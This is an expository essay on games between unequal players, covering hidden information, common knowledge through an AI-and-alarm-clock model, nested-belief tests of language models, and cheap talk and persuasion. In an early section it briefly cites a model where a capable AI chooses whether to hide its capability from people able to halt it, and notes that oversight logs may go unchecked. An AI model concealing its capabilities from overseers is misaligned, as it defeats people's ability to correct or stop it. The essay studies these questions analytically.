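# Games Between Unequal Players with Hidden Information

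## Unequal players: who can act, who can see, who can predict

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Any such situation counts as a game, including chess, a wage negotiation or a penalty kick. The economist Thomas Schelling called it an "interdependent decision problem", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* repeats.

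Textbook games often involve equal players, such as two firms with the same costs or two prisoners with the same options. Real encounters tend to be more lopsided. A burglar can watch a guard's rounds for a week before choosing a night to break in, while the guard never sees the burglar. At the extreme, one player acts but never sees the result, and the other sees the result but cannot act. Games between unequal players have drawn new interest because people now deal with AI systems that differ from them in what they can do, what they can see and how far ahead they can calculate. These differences do not all favour the same side.

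### Strategies and equilibrium

A game has players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each possible outcome. When chance affects the outcome, players care about their average payoff. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move.

A plan can only depend on differences the player can detect. In the lecture slides *Game Theory 2024*, Endriss (2024) models this by grouping the positions a player cannot tell apart and requiring the same action at every position in a group. Game theorists call such a group an information set. In chess, every information set holds a single position. In Battleship, the information set of a player about to fire contains every arrangement of enemy ships that fits the hits and misses so far.

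A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, that are all best responses to each other, so nobody gains by changing alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but players may have to randomise to reach it.

The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Imperfect Information* shows why with a penalty kick. The kicker is stronger on the right, where a shot scores with probability 0.9 if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and 0.3 if the goalkeeper guesses correctly. On the left, the figures are 0.6 and 0.2. A kicker who always shot right would face a goalkeeper who always covered that side, and would score 0.3 of the time. The kicker would then switch to the left, the goalkeeper would follow, and the reasoning would never settle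 unless both used a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. In the only equilibrium, the kicker shoots right 40 percent of the time and the goalkeeper covers that side 70 percent of the time. Neither has a reason to change, because the chance of a goal is 0.48 whichever way either of them goes on a given kick.

The penalty kick is in effect a zero-sum game, meaning that each player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Its value is 0.48, because the kicker can guarantee at least that much and the goalkeeper can hold the kicker to it. A goalkeeper who notices that a kicker goes right too often can hold that kicker below 0.48 by covering the right more. Game theorists call this exploitation, which means gaining more from an opponent's weakness than equilibrium play would give.

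### Hidden moves and hidden facts

Imperfect information and incomplete information are easy to confuse. In a game of imperfect information, a player must sometimes choose without knowing everything that has happened so far. Examples are Battleship and the penalty kick, where the goalkeeper has to dive before seeing where the ball goes. In a game of incomplete information, the players are unsure what game they are in, because they may not know what the other side wants or can do. Endriss's example is haggling, where the buyer does not know the lowest price the seller would accept.

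Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, showed how to turn the second kind into the first. The difficulty was that if two competing firms do not know each other's costs, each must form a belief about the other's costs, then a belief about the other's belief, and so on without limit. Harsanyi added an opening move by "nature", a lottery that draws both firms' costs before they choose their prices. Each firm sees its own draw but not its rival's, and both know the odds. The rival's unknown costs are now the result of an unseen move, so the ordinary tools apply. A player's type is what nature assigns to that player (payoffs, options, information), and private information is a relevant fact that one player knows and the other does not.

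The method requires both players to start from the same odds, so any later disagreement must come from something one of them has learned. *Chapter 2 Information Slides* (2014) illustrates this with a war. Germany and France both begin by giving Germany a 0.4 chance of victory, and Germany raises its figure to 0.6 only on discovering that its general is a genius. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose starting odds differ, but most applied models keep the assumption of shared odds, which is a strong assumption for two people and probably a stronger one for a person and a machine.

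Players with private information give some of it away when they move, and an opponent can use Bayes' rule to work out how much. In an example from the same slides, Jones does not know which of three games he is playing, and gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.1 and C 0.2. Smith knows the game and chooses "Large" in A and B and "Small" in C. When Jones sees Large, he can rule out C, and the probability of A rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. In general, the rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance that it would have produced the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

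Suppose instead that Smith picks Large with probability 0.2 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.3 in C. The same move now lowers Jones's belief in A from 0.7 to about 0.54. Interpreting a move therefore requires some idea of the strategy behind it, and an informed player who randomises has some control over how much the other side learns.

### Five ways to be unequal

Players can be unequal in at least five respects, and being ahead in one guarantees nothing about the others.

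The most obvious way players can be unequal is in the actions available to them. In the model from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), people can halt an AI system or let it continue, while a highly capable AI chooses whether to show or hide its capability.

Players also differ in what they see of each other's moves. A company may log every command its AI agent runs, but the agent may process more documents in an afternoon than anyone at the company will ever check.

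Private information concerns facts about the world or the players. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the standard example of a used car sale, which comes from the economist George Akerlof. The seller knows the car's condition, but the buyer cannot rely on the seller's word, so a good car may go unsold. A person and an AI can both have private information, since the AI may know how capable it is while the person knows what she wants from it.

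Players also differ in their power to commit, meaning to fix a choice in advance so that others can rely on it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents may be able to base their play on each other's source code, which would let them make binding promises that no person can make. But the same agent may be unable to promise anything about next month if its owner can reprogram its preferences.

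The fifth inequality is in the power to reason and predict, which is easy to mistake for better information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models the two separately. In one model, an attacker and a defender know every payoff but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies, which an AI adviser can find for them. In the other, they lack a fact about the world that the AI has. A person playing chess against a strong program sees the same board and has the same kinds of moves, but still loses. However, the program's developer can run a copy of it to find out what it will do next, while the program has no copy of the developer to run.

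### One advantage, two games

The effect of an inequality between players depends on the game, as two very small games show. In both, one player sees the other's move before choosing.

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If neither sees the other's choice, the only equilibrium is for each to play heads half the time, and the value of the game is 0. *Economics 109 Practice Problems 1* (Crawford, 2002) gives one player a spy who always reports the other's choice correctly. The player with the spy wins 1 every time, so the spy is worth 1 per round.

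Randomising no longer protects the watched player, because the spy reports which side of the coin is up after any randomising is over. If the spy had reported only that the player chooses heads half the time, the value would have stayed at 0. An equilibrium mixed strategy in a zero-sum game is safe against an opponent who knows the probabilities, but not against one who sees the move. The same is true of the penalty kick, where a goalkeeper who could see the direction of the shot in time would cut the chance of a goal from 0.48 to 0.3, and a kicker who could see the dive first would raise it to 0.6.

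A spy is worth less when its reports are less reliable. If they are correct with probability p, the watcher can expect to win 2p − 1 times the stake per round, or half the stake at p = 3/4. In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024), both players spy. Each prepares a move, gets a noisy look at the other's preparations, and goes ahead only if that look suggests it will win. If either backs out, both start again. Since only one can win, both go ahead only when one has read the other correctly and the other has misread. With reading accuracies of 3/4 and 2/3, the more accurate player wins 3/5 of the time. If that player can also force the contest whenever its look suggests it will win, the figure rises to 3/4. This increase comes entirely from the inequality in actions, since neither player's accuracy has changed.

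In the second game, also from *Reasoning with Imperfect Information*, two people want to spend an afternoon together. One prefers football and the other shopping. The payoffs, with the football fan's first, are (2,1) if both go to the football, (1,2) if both go shopping, and (0,0) if they end up apart.

When both players choose without seeing the other's choice, there are three equilibria: both go to the football, both go to the shops, or each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. In this third, mixed equilibrium, they meet with probability 4/9 and receive an average payoff of 2/3 each, which is less than either player gets in the other two equilibria.

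Now the fan chooses first, and the shopper sees the choice. If the fan goes to the football, the shopper can follow and get 1, or go shopping alone and get 0. The fan can work this out in advance, so the fan goes to the football and gets 2. The textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* sets the same game as an exercise, in which the first mover leaves a message saying where she has gone.

The message matters because it lets the shopper see the first move. Game theorists since John von Neumann have held that if the shopper could not see that move, its timing should make no difference, because the shopper would know no more than if both players had chosen at once. Hammond (2007), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, notes that people's behaviour in experiments seems to contradict this.

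The first mover's advantage also depends on being unable to turn back. In another of Crawford's variations, the first mover may revise the choice after the second mover has chosen. The fan will then go wherever the shopper goes, since 1 is better than 0. The shopper therefore goes shopping and collects the 2, and the fan gains nothing from the shopper having seen the first choice.

So with the same inequality, the watched player loses 1 in matching pennies but gets the best available outcome in the coordination game. The results differ because the effect of being watched depends on how far the players' interests conflict. In matching pennies, anything the watcher gains from the information is an equal loss to the watched player. In the coordination game, the watcher does best by going to the same place as the watched player, which is what the watched player wanted.

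Seeing the fan's move can help or hurt the shopper. It gives the shopper a certain payoff of 1, which is better than the expected 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. But if the pair would otherwise have gone shopping, it lowers the shopper's payoff by 1. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) describes the general pattern that when moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the second mover.

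The shopper loses because the fan knows that the shopper is looking. If the shopper could look in secret, a fan who expected an afternoon at the shops would still go there. Most models assume that the rules of the game, including who sees what, are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), students each privately know that their instructor will be late, and this becomes common knowledge when one of them says so aloud in class. Players often have only the first few of these levels of knowledge, and that can change what they do. Kuhle quotes the tennis player Andre Agassi, who could tell where Boris Becker would serve from the position of Becker's tongue, because Becker did not know that it gave his serve away.

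Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that almost any combination is possible once players interact. Extra information can help everybody, only the player who receives it, or only the player who does not, or it can hurt both. The 2014 slides give an example in which it hurts both. Two workers know that their employer will fire one of them at random and promote the other. The fired worker will end up with nothing and the promoted worker with 100. Both dislike risk, so they agree to share and are sure of 50 each. If they learn who will be fired before they make this agreement, the worker who is safe has no reason to share.

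In zero-sum games where the players hold common beliefs, more information never hurts the player who receives it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel note that it doesn't hurt a team either, since its members want the same thing and can ignore whatever does not help. More information can hurt a player when the players' interests only partly conflict, as they do in most dealings between people and probably in most dealings between people and AI.

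In an example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender can guess which of two equally likely states the world is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess lowers the defender's payoff by 10, so without help the defender declines, the attacker plays the best response to that, and the defender gets 3. The example then adds an AI that knows the state, tries to help the defender, and can speak to the defender in private. A correct guess gives the defender 1 more than declining, whatever the attacker does, so the AI will always reveal the state. The attacker foresees this and switches to the action that does better against a correct guess, which leaves the defender with 2. The defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing, but once the AI knows the state, speaking always helps the defender more.

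## The alarm clock: one player acts without seeing, the other sees without acting

Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, describe a game in which only one player can act and only the other can see the game's state. The story is set in 2052, when a personal AI assistant can read the memory of its owner's alarm clock. The clock has two buttons. "Reset" turns the alarm off, whatever state it was in, and "toggle" switches it between on and off. The manufacturer saved money by leaving out any light or display, so the owner cannot see whether the alarm is on. She may also have hit a button in her sleep, so in the morning she does not know its state. The AI always sees whether the alarm is on, but it does not see which button she presses, and it has no buttons of its own.

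The AI has noticed that it can estimate the owner's mood if it can tell whether she set the alarm knowingly or gambled. The owner has noticed this too and wants to manipulate the AI, so she tries to work out what it knows about what she knows. Farestam and Gurov argue that the AI cannot always tell what the owner knows, because no number of resets makes it common knowledge that the alarm is off, even though one reset is enough for both players to know it.

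Computer scientists call this a game of imperfect information against Nature, because Nature decides whatever the players' actions leave open. Here Nature moves once, to decide whether the alarm is on in the morning. This game is small enough to work out by hand, but others of its kind can be very hard to analyse. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such game, whether the players ever reach common knowledge of the current state within a given part of the game.

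### Levels of knowledge

A history is a complete record of how the alarm began, each press, and the alarm's state after each press. The owner remembers her presses and the AI remembers the states, so neither has the whole record. Two histories are indistinguishable to the owner if they contain the same presses in the same order, and indistinguishable to the AI if they contain the same sequence of "on" and "off". In the model, the AI can at least tell that a press has happened.

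A player knows a fact if it is true in every history she cannot distinguish from the actual one. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) write E for "everyone knows that", E^2 for "everyone knows that everyone knows that", and E^k for the phrase repeated k times. A fact is common knowledge if E^k is true of it for every k.

People do care about the first few levels. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white evening gown, and she glares at him. He knows it was his fault, and he can see that she knows. He still says "It was my fault", because he wants her to know that he knows.

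After one press of the alarm clock, there are four possible histories:

- A: the alarm began off, the owner pressed reset, and it stayed off.
- B: the alarm began on, she pressed reset, and it went off.
- C: the alarm began on, she pressed toggle, and it went off.
- D: the alarm began off, she pressed toggle, and it went on.

The owner cannot tell A from B, because she pressed reset in both. The AI cannot tell B from C, because it saw the alarm go from on to off in both. The owner cannot tell C from D. The four histories therefore form a chain, A–B–C–D, and only D ends with the alarm on.

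Suppose A happened. The owner cannot rule out B. In B, the AI could not rule out C, and in C the owner could not rule out D, where the alarm is on. So the owner does not know that the AI knows that the owner knows that the alarm is off. In general, E^k is true of "the alarm is off" if every history within k steps along the chain ends with the alarm off. The nearest history that ends with the alarm on is three steps from A, so at A, E and E^2 are true and E^3 is false. It is only two steps from B, so at B, E is true and E^2 is false.

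After two presses there are eight histories, which again form a single chain.

| | Alarm began | Presses | What the AI saw | Who confuses it with the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | reset, reset | off, off, off | owner |
| 2 | on | reset, reset | on, off, off | AI |
| 3 | on | toggle, reset | on, off, off | owner |
| 4 | off | toggle, reset | off, on, off | AI |
| 5 | off | toggle, toggle | off, on, off | owner |
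| 6 | on | toggle, toggle | on, off, on | AI |
| 7 | on | reset, toggle | on, off, on | owner |
| 8 | off | reset, toggle | off, off, on | – |

After pressing reset twice, the owner is in row 1 or row 2. The nearest row that ends in "on" is row 6, which is five steps from row 1 and four steps from row 2. The second reset has therefore added two levels of knowledge in either case. The owner gets no reply from the AI, but she knows from the rules that the AI has just seen the alarm stay off after a press and that only a reset could have kept it off.

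### Checking the theorem

With three or more presses, the AI can confuse more than two histories at once, so there are shortcuts between histories and they no longer form a simple chain. But we can still count the steps from n resets to the nearest history that ends in "on".

At the start of the walk, the list of presses ends with a run of n resets. This run must shrink to nothing, because a history can end in "on" only if the last press was a toggle. A step that the owner cannot detect changes only the alarm's initial state, so it never shortens the run. A step that the AI cannot detect can replace a reset with a toggle, but only where the press turned the alarm from on to off. Within a run of resets, only the first press can have done that, since the alarm stays off afterward. Each such step therefore shortens the run by at most one, and the walk needs at least n of them.

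Two AI steps in a row amount to a single AI step, so an owner step must separate each AI step from the next, which takes n − 1 owner steps. The last step of the walk must also be an owner step, because it changes the alarm's final state and the AI would notice that, which brings the total to 2n. If the alarm began off, the walk needs one more owner step at the start, because an AI that has seen the alarm stay off throughout knows that every press was a reset and cannot confuse this history with any other. Alternating the two kinds of step, and turning the first remaining reset into a toggle each time, gives walks of exactly these lengths, as in rows 1 to 6 of the table.

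So the nearest "on" is 2n + 1 steps away if the alarm began off and 2n steps away if it began on. The number of levels of "everyone knows" that hold is one less than this distance, or 2n if the alarm began off and 2n − 1 if it began on.

Farestam and Gurov state 2n for both. The mistake seems to come from the start of their proof by induction on the number of resets. Before any press there are two histories, one with the alarm on and one with it off, and they treat both as ending in "off". The rest of the argument covers only the alarm that began off, for which 2n is correct.

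The correction is small and does not change the main result. However many times the owner presses reset, the number of levels is finite, so it never becomes common knowledge that the alarm is off.

### Can the owner trick the AI?

The paper draws two conclusions from the theorem that are harder to defend. The first is that the AI cannot always know what the owner knows. This is true, but not because common knowledge fails. If the alarm began off and the owner presses only reset, the AI works out every press and so knows everything she knows. Common knowledge still fails, because the owner cannot tell that the AI has worked this out. The AI is in doubt when the alarm was on and one press turns it off, because it cannot tell whether she pressed reset or happened to toggle it off. If she then presses reset, the alarm stays off, and the AI can tell what she now knows.

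The other conclusion is that if the AI can reason to a nesting depth of at most 10, the owner can "trick" it into an incorrect state of knowledge with just five resets. But after five resets on an alarm that began off, E through E^10 are all true. The first false statement is E^11, which an AI that stops at ten levels never considers. It makes a mistake only if it assumes that all the deeper statements are true too. If the alarm began on, E^10 is false, and the AI can discover this.

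It is also unclear what the owner would gain from the AI's limited depth. The model has no payoffs, so it has no best responses or equilibria, and neither player can exploit the other. The AI in the story wants to know whether the owner knows the state of the alarm. That question is only two levels deep, so an error at the eleventh level would not affect the answer. Showing that the owner benefits would require adding payoffs that depend on those deeper levels.

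### How deep language models go

Tests of nested belief in language models have produced very different results, mostly because they measure different things. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) gave people and models short stories followed by true-or-false statements about what the characters thought about each other's thoughts. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on the most deeply nested statements, classed as sixth-order in the test. The researchers ran the models in 2023 and January 2024, although the paper came out in January 2026.

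*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such questions are shallower than they look. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and all see each other watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but anyone who remembers the last move can answer it. Its measure of depth is therefore the number of different events in the story that a reader needs to work out all the layers. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions required four different events. None of the statements in the test by Street and colleagues required more than three.

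You and colleagues then wrote new stories in which every layer depends on a different event. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, answered without any reasoning steps. Their average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 44.6% on second-order and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol, the best of the four, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. The models did much better when they could reason before answering, averaging 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. People scored about 9% on the fourth- and fifth-order questions combined, but this was a small pilot with three stories, which the participants could not reread.

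Accuracy was well short of perfect at the second level and mostly fell from there, so there is no sign here of a system that reasons perfectly down to some level and then stops. You and colleagues found that many errors from two smaller open models were correct answers to a shallower question. At the fourth order, this was true of 75% of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B. A model that did this with the alarm clock would answer that E^11 is true because some shallower level is true, which is the error the owner's trick requires. The trick may therefore have some merit, but it would depend on a habit of substituting easier questions, not on a fixed limit of ten levels.

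The same experiments also suggest a simple defence. You et al. had the models translate each story into a list of who saw what and who saw whom seeing it, then used an ordinary program to answer the nested question. With reasoning switched on, average accuracy rose to 83.2% at the fourth order and 85.8% at the fifth. In the alarm clock, the list of who sees what has only two lines, and a program could check hundreds of levels. An AI could also prove the theorem by induction instead of counting levels.

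Even shallow questions can cause trouble when the players know different things. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model tried to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy had a profession. In one version, only the first copy knew the other's profession, and both knew this. The first copy should have picked the word that fit the other's profession, because the other couldn't adapt to a profession it didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time, but most of the 14 models succeeded in only about 20 to 30 percent of games, usually because the informed copy failed to allow for the other's ignorance. In their written reasoning, models often treated private knowledge as shared.

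### When common knowledge matters

The alarm clock shows that common knowledge can be impossible to attain, but the game doesn't require it. Common knowledge matters much more in the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture.

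The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. If it arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first does not know that the second knows it, so the second sends a confirmation. The second general then does not know whether the confirmation has arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, whereas each further reset of the alarm adds two.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some plan led to an attack after ten messages. The sender of the tenth cannot tell whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack whether or not he receives it, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. The tenth message was therefore unnecessary, and the same argument removes the ninth, the eighth and all the others, leaving an attack with no messages, which neither general had planned.

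Halpern and Moses proved that whenever the generals attack, the attack must be common knowledge between them. They also proved a more general result, restated in *Common knowledge revisited*, that if messages may fail to arrive, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without them. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* concludes that the generals fail because common knowledge is both necessary and unattainable. In the alarm clock, common knowledge is also unattainable, but it is not necessary.

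The generals in this problem insist on certainty. A real general might accept a small risk, but *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that accepting one does not necessarily help. In the version used in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014), the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the first general knows which. If the enemy is weak, her computer automatically emails the second general's computer, which sends a confirmation, which the first computer confirms, and so on until an email gets lost. Each general sees only how many emails his or her own computer has sent. Each general gets 1 if both attack a weak enemy, loses 2 by attacking alone or attacking a strong enemy, and gets 0 by staying put.

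It is therefore worth attacking a weak enemy only if the other general will attack with probability at least 2/3. A second general who has received no email thinks the enemy is probably strong and stays put. If the first general's computer has sent one email and received no reply, either the email or the reply got lost. If each email has a 10% chance of getting lost, the probability that the first email got lost is 0.1, and the probability that it arrived but the reply got lost is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second general is therefore slightly more likely to have heard nothing and stay put, so the first general stays put too. A second general who has received one email also stays put, because the first general's computer has probably sent only one. The same reasoning applies to any number of emails. The generals never attack, even after a thousand confirmations, although attacking together would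 be an equilibrium if it were common knowledge that the enemy was weak.

Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave like this. Strzalecki gives one reason they might not. In his model, each general can reason only a limited number of steps and believes that the other can reason fewer. If the least sophisticated generals simply attack, then a general who thinks one step ahead will attack on learning that the enemy is weak, and more sophisticated generals will attack after some further emails. As long as the sophisticated generals believe they are mostly facing much simpler opponents, everyone will attack after a certain number of emails. Strzalecki cites an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer in which people did coordinate after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more messages, until they could no longer coordinate.

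This is another reason to be careful with the claim about tricking the AI. In the electronic mail game, limited depth of reasoning helps both generals because they want the same thing.

### Nearly common knowledge

In all these models, a player either knows a fact or does not. An AI that sees the alarm go off does not know that the owner pressed reset, even if she presses toggle only once in a thousand mornings. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with belief of at least some probability p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end.

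There is a shortcut for checking this, which sounds as hard to verify as common knowledge. An event is p-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event happens.

Suppose that 95% of the owner's presses are resets, whatever the state of the alarm, and that she has just pressed reset once. She is certain that she pressed reset. The AI is also certain of this if it saw the alarm stay off, and if it saw the alarm go from on to off, it gives a reset a probability of 0.95. The event "she pressed reset" is therefore 0.95-evident. Whenever it happens, both players know that the alarm is off, so "the alarm is off" is common 0.95-belief after a single press.

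More resets can raise this figure. Suppose the presses are independent. After three resets, the relevant event includes every sequence of presses that is hard to tell apart from three resets, except three toggles in a row. The AI confuses three toggles with a sequence in this event only if it has seen the alarm go off twice, and then it gives them a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so "the alarm is off" is common 0.9975-belief.

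For many purposes this is as good as common knowledge. Suppose the owner and the AI have the generals' payoffs, so that each gains 1 if both act while the alarm is off, and a player who acts alone or while the alarm is on loses 2. After one press, the owner acts if she pressed reset, and the AI acts if the alarm is off. An AI that has seen the alarm go from on to off expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 from acting, more than the 0 it would get by doing nothing. An owner who pressed reset is sure of getting 1. If she pressed toggle, and the alarm was equally likely to have begun on or off, acting would lose her 0.5 on average, so she does nothing. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it remains one as long as at least two thirds of her presses are resets.

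The generals with their emails are worse off because their doubts are so large. Each thinks it more likely than not that the last email from their own computer got lost. So however many emails arrive, the enemy's weakness never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, and the generals need a p of 2/3.

The reply's 95% figure describes an owner with fixed habits, but the owner in the story wants to manipulate the AI. If she gained from the AI misjudging her, she would choose how often to press toggle with that in mind, and the AI could not rely on the 95% figure.

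### A light or a log

If the players do need common knowledge, a small change to the clock will provide it. Berwanger and Mathew call an event self-evident if every player knows about it whenever it happens. A fact is common knowledge exactly when some self-evident event has happened that guarantees the fact. In the original game, no self-evident event guarantees that the alarm is off, because a chain of confusions always leads to a history in which it is on.

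Suppose the manufacturer adds a light that shows when the alarm is on. The owner can now see the state, the AI already could, and both know this. "The alarm is off" is now self-evident, so it is common knowledge whenever it is true, even before she has pressed anything. Berwanger and Mathew also show that when players are certain to keep regaining common knowledge of the state, an algorithm can determine whether they have a joint strategy that always wins. The light guarantees that the players keep regaining it. Without the light, if the owner presses reset forever, they never have common knowledge of the state.

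A log of presses that the AI can read would also work, but only after a reset. A single reset is enough to make it common knowledge that the alarm is off, because it is then self-evident to both players that the last press was a reset. An owner who has only pressed toggle still does not know whether the alarm is on. If the AI could speak, it could announce the state aloud, and neither the log nor the reset would be needed.

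The log has to be public, meaning the owner knows the AI reads it. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a group of children, several of whom have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father tells the group that at least one of them is muddy, which they can all see already, and then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that she is muddy herself. If k children are muddy, those k all answer yes the kth time he asks. If he had instead told each child privately, without the others noticing, they would never have worked it out. Similarly, if the AI reads the log in secret, it learns which button the owner pressed, but the owner is as unsure as before about what the AI knows.

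## The adviser: the player who knows can speak but not act

If the AI in the alarm clock story could speak, its owner could rely on what it told her only if it had no reason to mislead her. Financial advisers, estate agents and salespeople know things their customers do not, and usually have a stake in what the customer decides. Such an adviser cannot act, so his influence depends on what he says and how much of it the customer believes.

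Economists have two standard models of this situation. In cheap talk, the adviser learns the facts and then says whatever suits him. In Bayesian persuasion, he first commits to a rule for what he will reveal, and the listener knows the rule.

### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if sending it does not itself lower the adviser's payoff and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides' interests only partly agree. The adviser divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth is in.

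Wolitzky's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the standard example, which could describe a financial adviser who knows what fraction of a client's savings should go into shares. The client knows only that every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be right. Her loss is the square of the difference between the fraction she chooses and the right one. The adviser earns commission on shares, so he would like her to choose a fraction that is higher than the right one by a fixed amount, say 1/20. His loss is the square of the difference between her choice and that higher fraction. They both know this fixed amount, which is called his bias.

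If the client believed every figure the adviser gave, he would add 1/20 to the truth. She would expect this and subtract 1/20, so he would add 1/10, and so on. There is no equilibrium in which he tells her the exact figure.

Vaguer messages can work because they leave the adviser only lies that would move the client's choice too far. Suppose he says "low" for anything up to 2/15, "medium" from there to 7/15, and "high" above that. The client's best response is to choose the middle of whichever range she hears, which is 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15. If the right fraction is 0.10, the adviser would like her to choose 0.15. "Low" leads her to choose about 0.07 and "medium" leads her to choose 0.30, which is further from 0.15, so he truthfully says "low".

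The cuts at 2/15 and 7/15 follow from the bias. At each cut, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or he would misreport on one side of it. The fraction he wants there is 1/20 above the cut and must lie halfway between the client's two responses, so the upper response is 1/10 further from the cut than the lower one. Each response is in the middle of its range, so each range is 1/5 longer than the one below it. Three ranges of length x, x + 1/5 and x + 2/5 add up to 1 when x = 2/15. A fourth range is impossible because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5.

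"High" therefore covers more than half of all cases, while "low" is fairly precise. The client learns most when the adviser speaks against the adviser's own interest.

In another set of slides, *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives that with a bias of b, an equilibrium with N different messages exists only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. So once the bias reaches 1/4, the adviser can convey nothing. Dean also points out that the adviser could use any words as messages, even the names of football teams. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium too, in which the adviser talks at random and the decision-maker ignores him.

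With three messages, the client's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she had no advice. The adviser's average loss is about 0.018. It would be only 0.0025 if he could prove he was telling the exact truth, so being hard to believe hurts him too. With a bias this small, the client would do better to let him choose for her than to ask for advice, because his choice would be only 1/20 too high and her loss would fall to 0.0025.

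Some advisers want the same thing whatever the facts are. A seller with one product always wants the buyer to buy it, so his praise is uninformative. But Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who can still say something useful. To the buyer, each product and keeping her money are all worth random amounts between 0 and 1. Without advice, she buys half the time. If the seller tells her which product is better, she buys two thirds of the time, and he has no reason to lie because he earns the same from either sale. By the same logic, if every product paid the same commission, a customer could trust a shopping chatbot's advice on which one to buy, but not on whether to buy one.

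### Bayesian persuasion

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the adviser commit to what he will reveal. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result.

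If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. He does best with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

She does this even though she knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions. The result is still real evidence, because guilty defendants are more likely to be incriminated than innocent ones, but she does equally well whether she uses it or ignores it. If she acquits everyone, she is right about the 70 innocent defendants. If she follows the evidence, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is also 70, so only the prosecutor benefits from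 the investigation.

Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor in one respect, because the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all cases, must equal her initial belief. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 of 100 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, which averages to the initial 30%. But her verdict depends only on whether her belief reaches 50%, so the prosecutor raises it to exactly that level in as many cases as he can and accepts acquittal in the rest.

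The prosecutor needs commitment to get his 60 convictions. With cheap talk, where he could investigate in private and then report whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would acquit them all.

### What the listener can do

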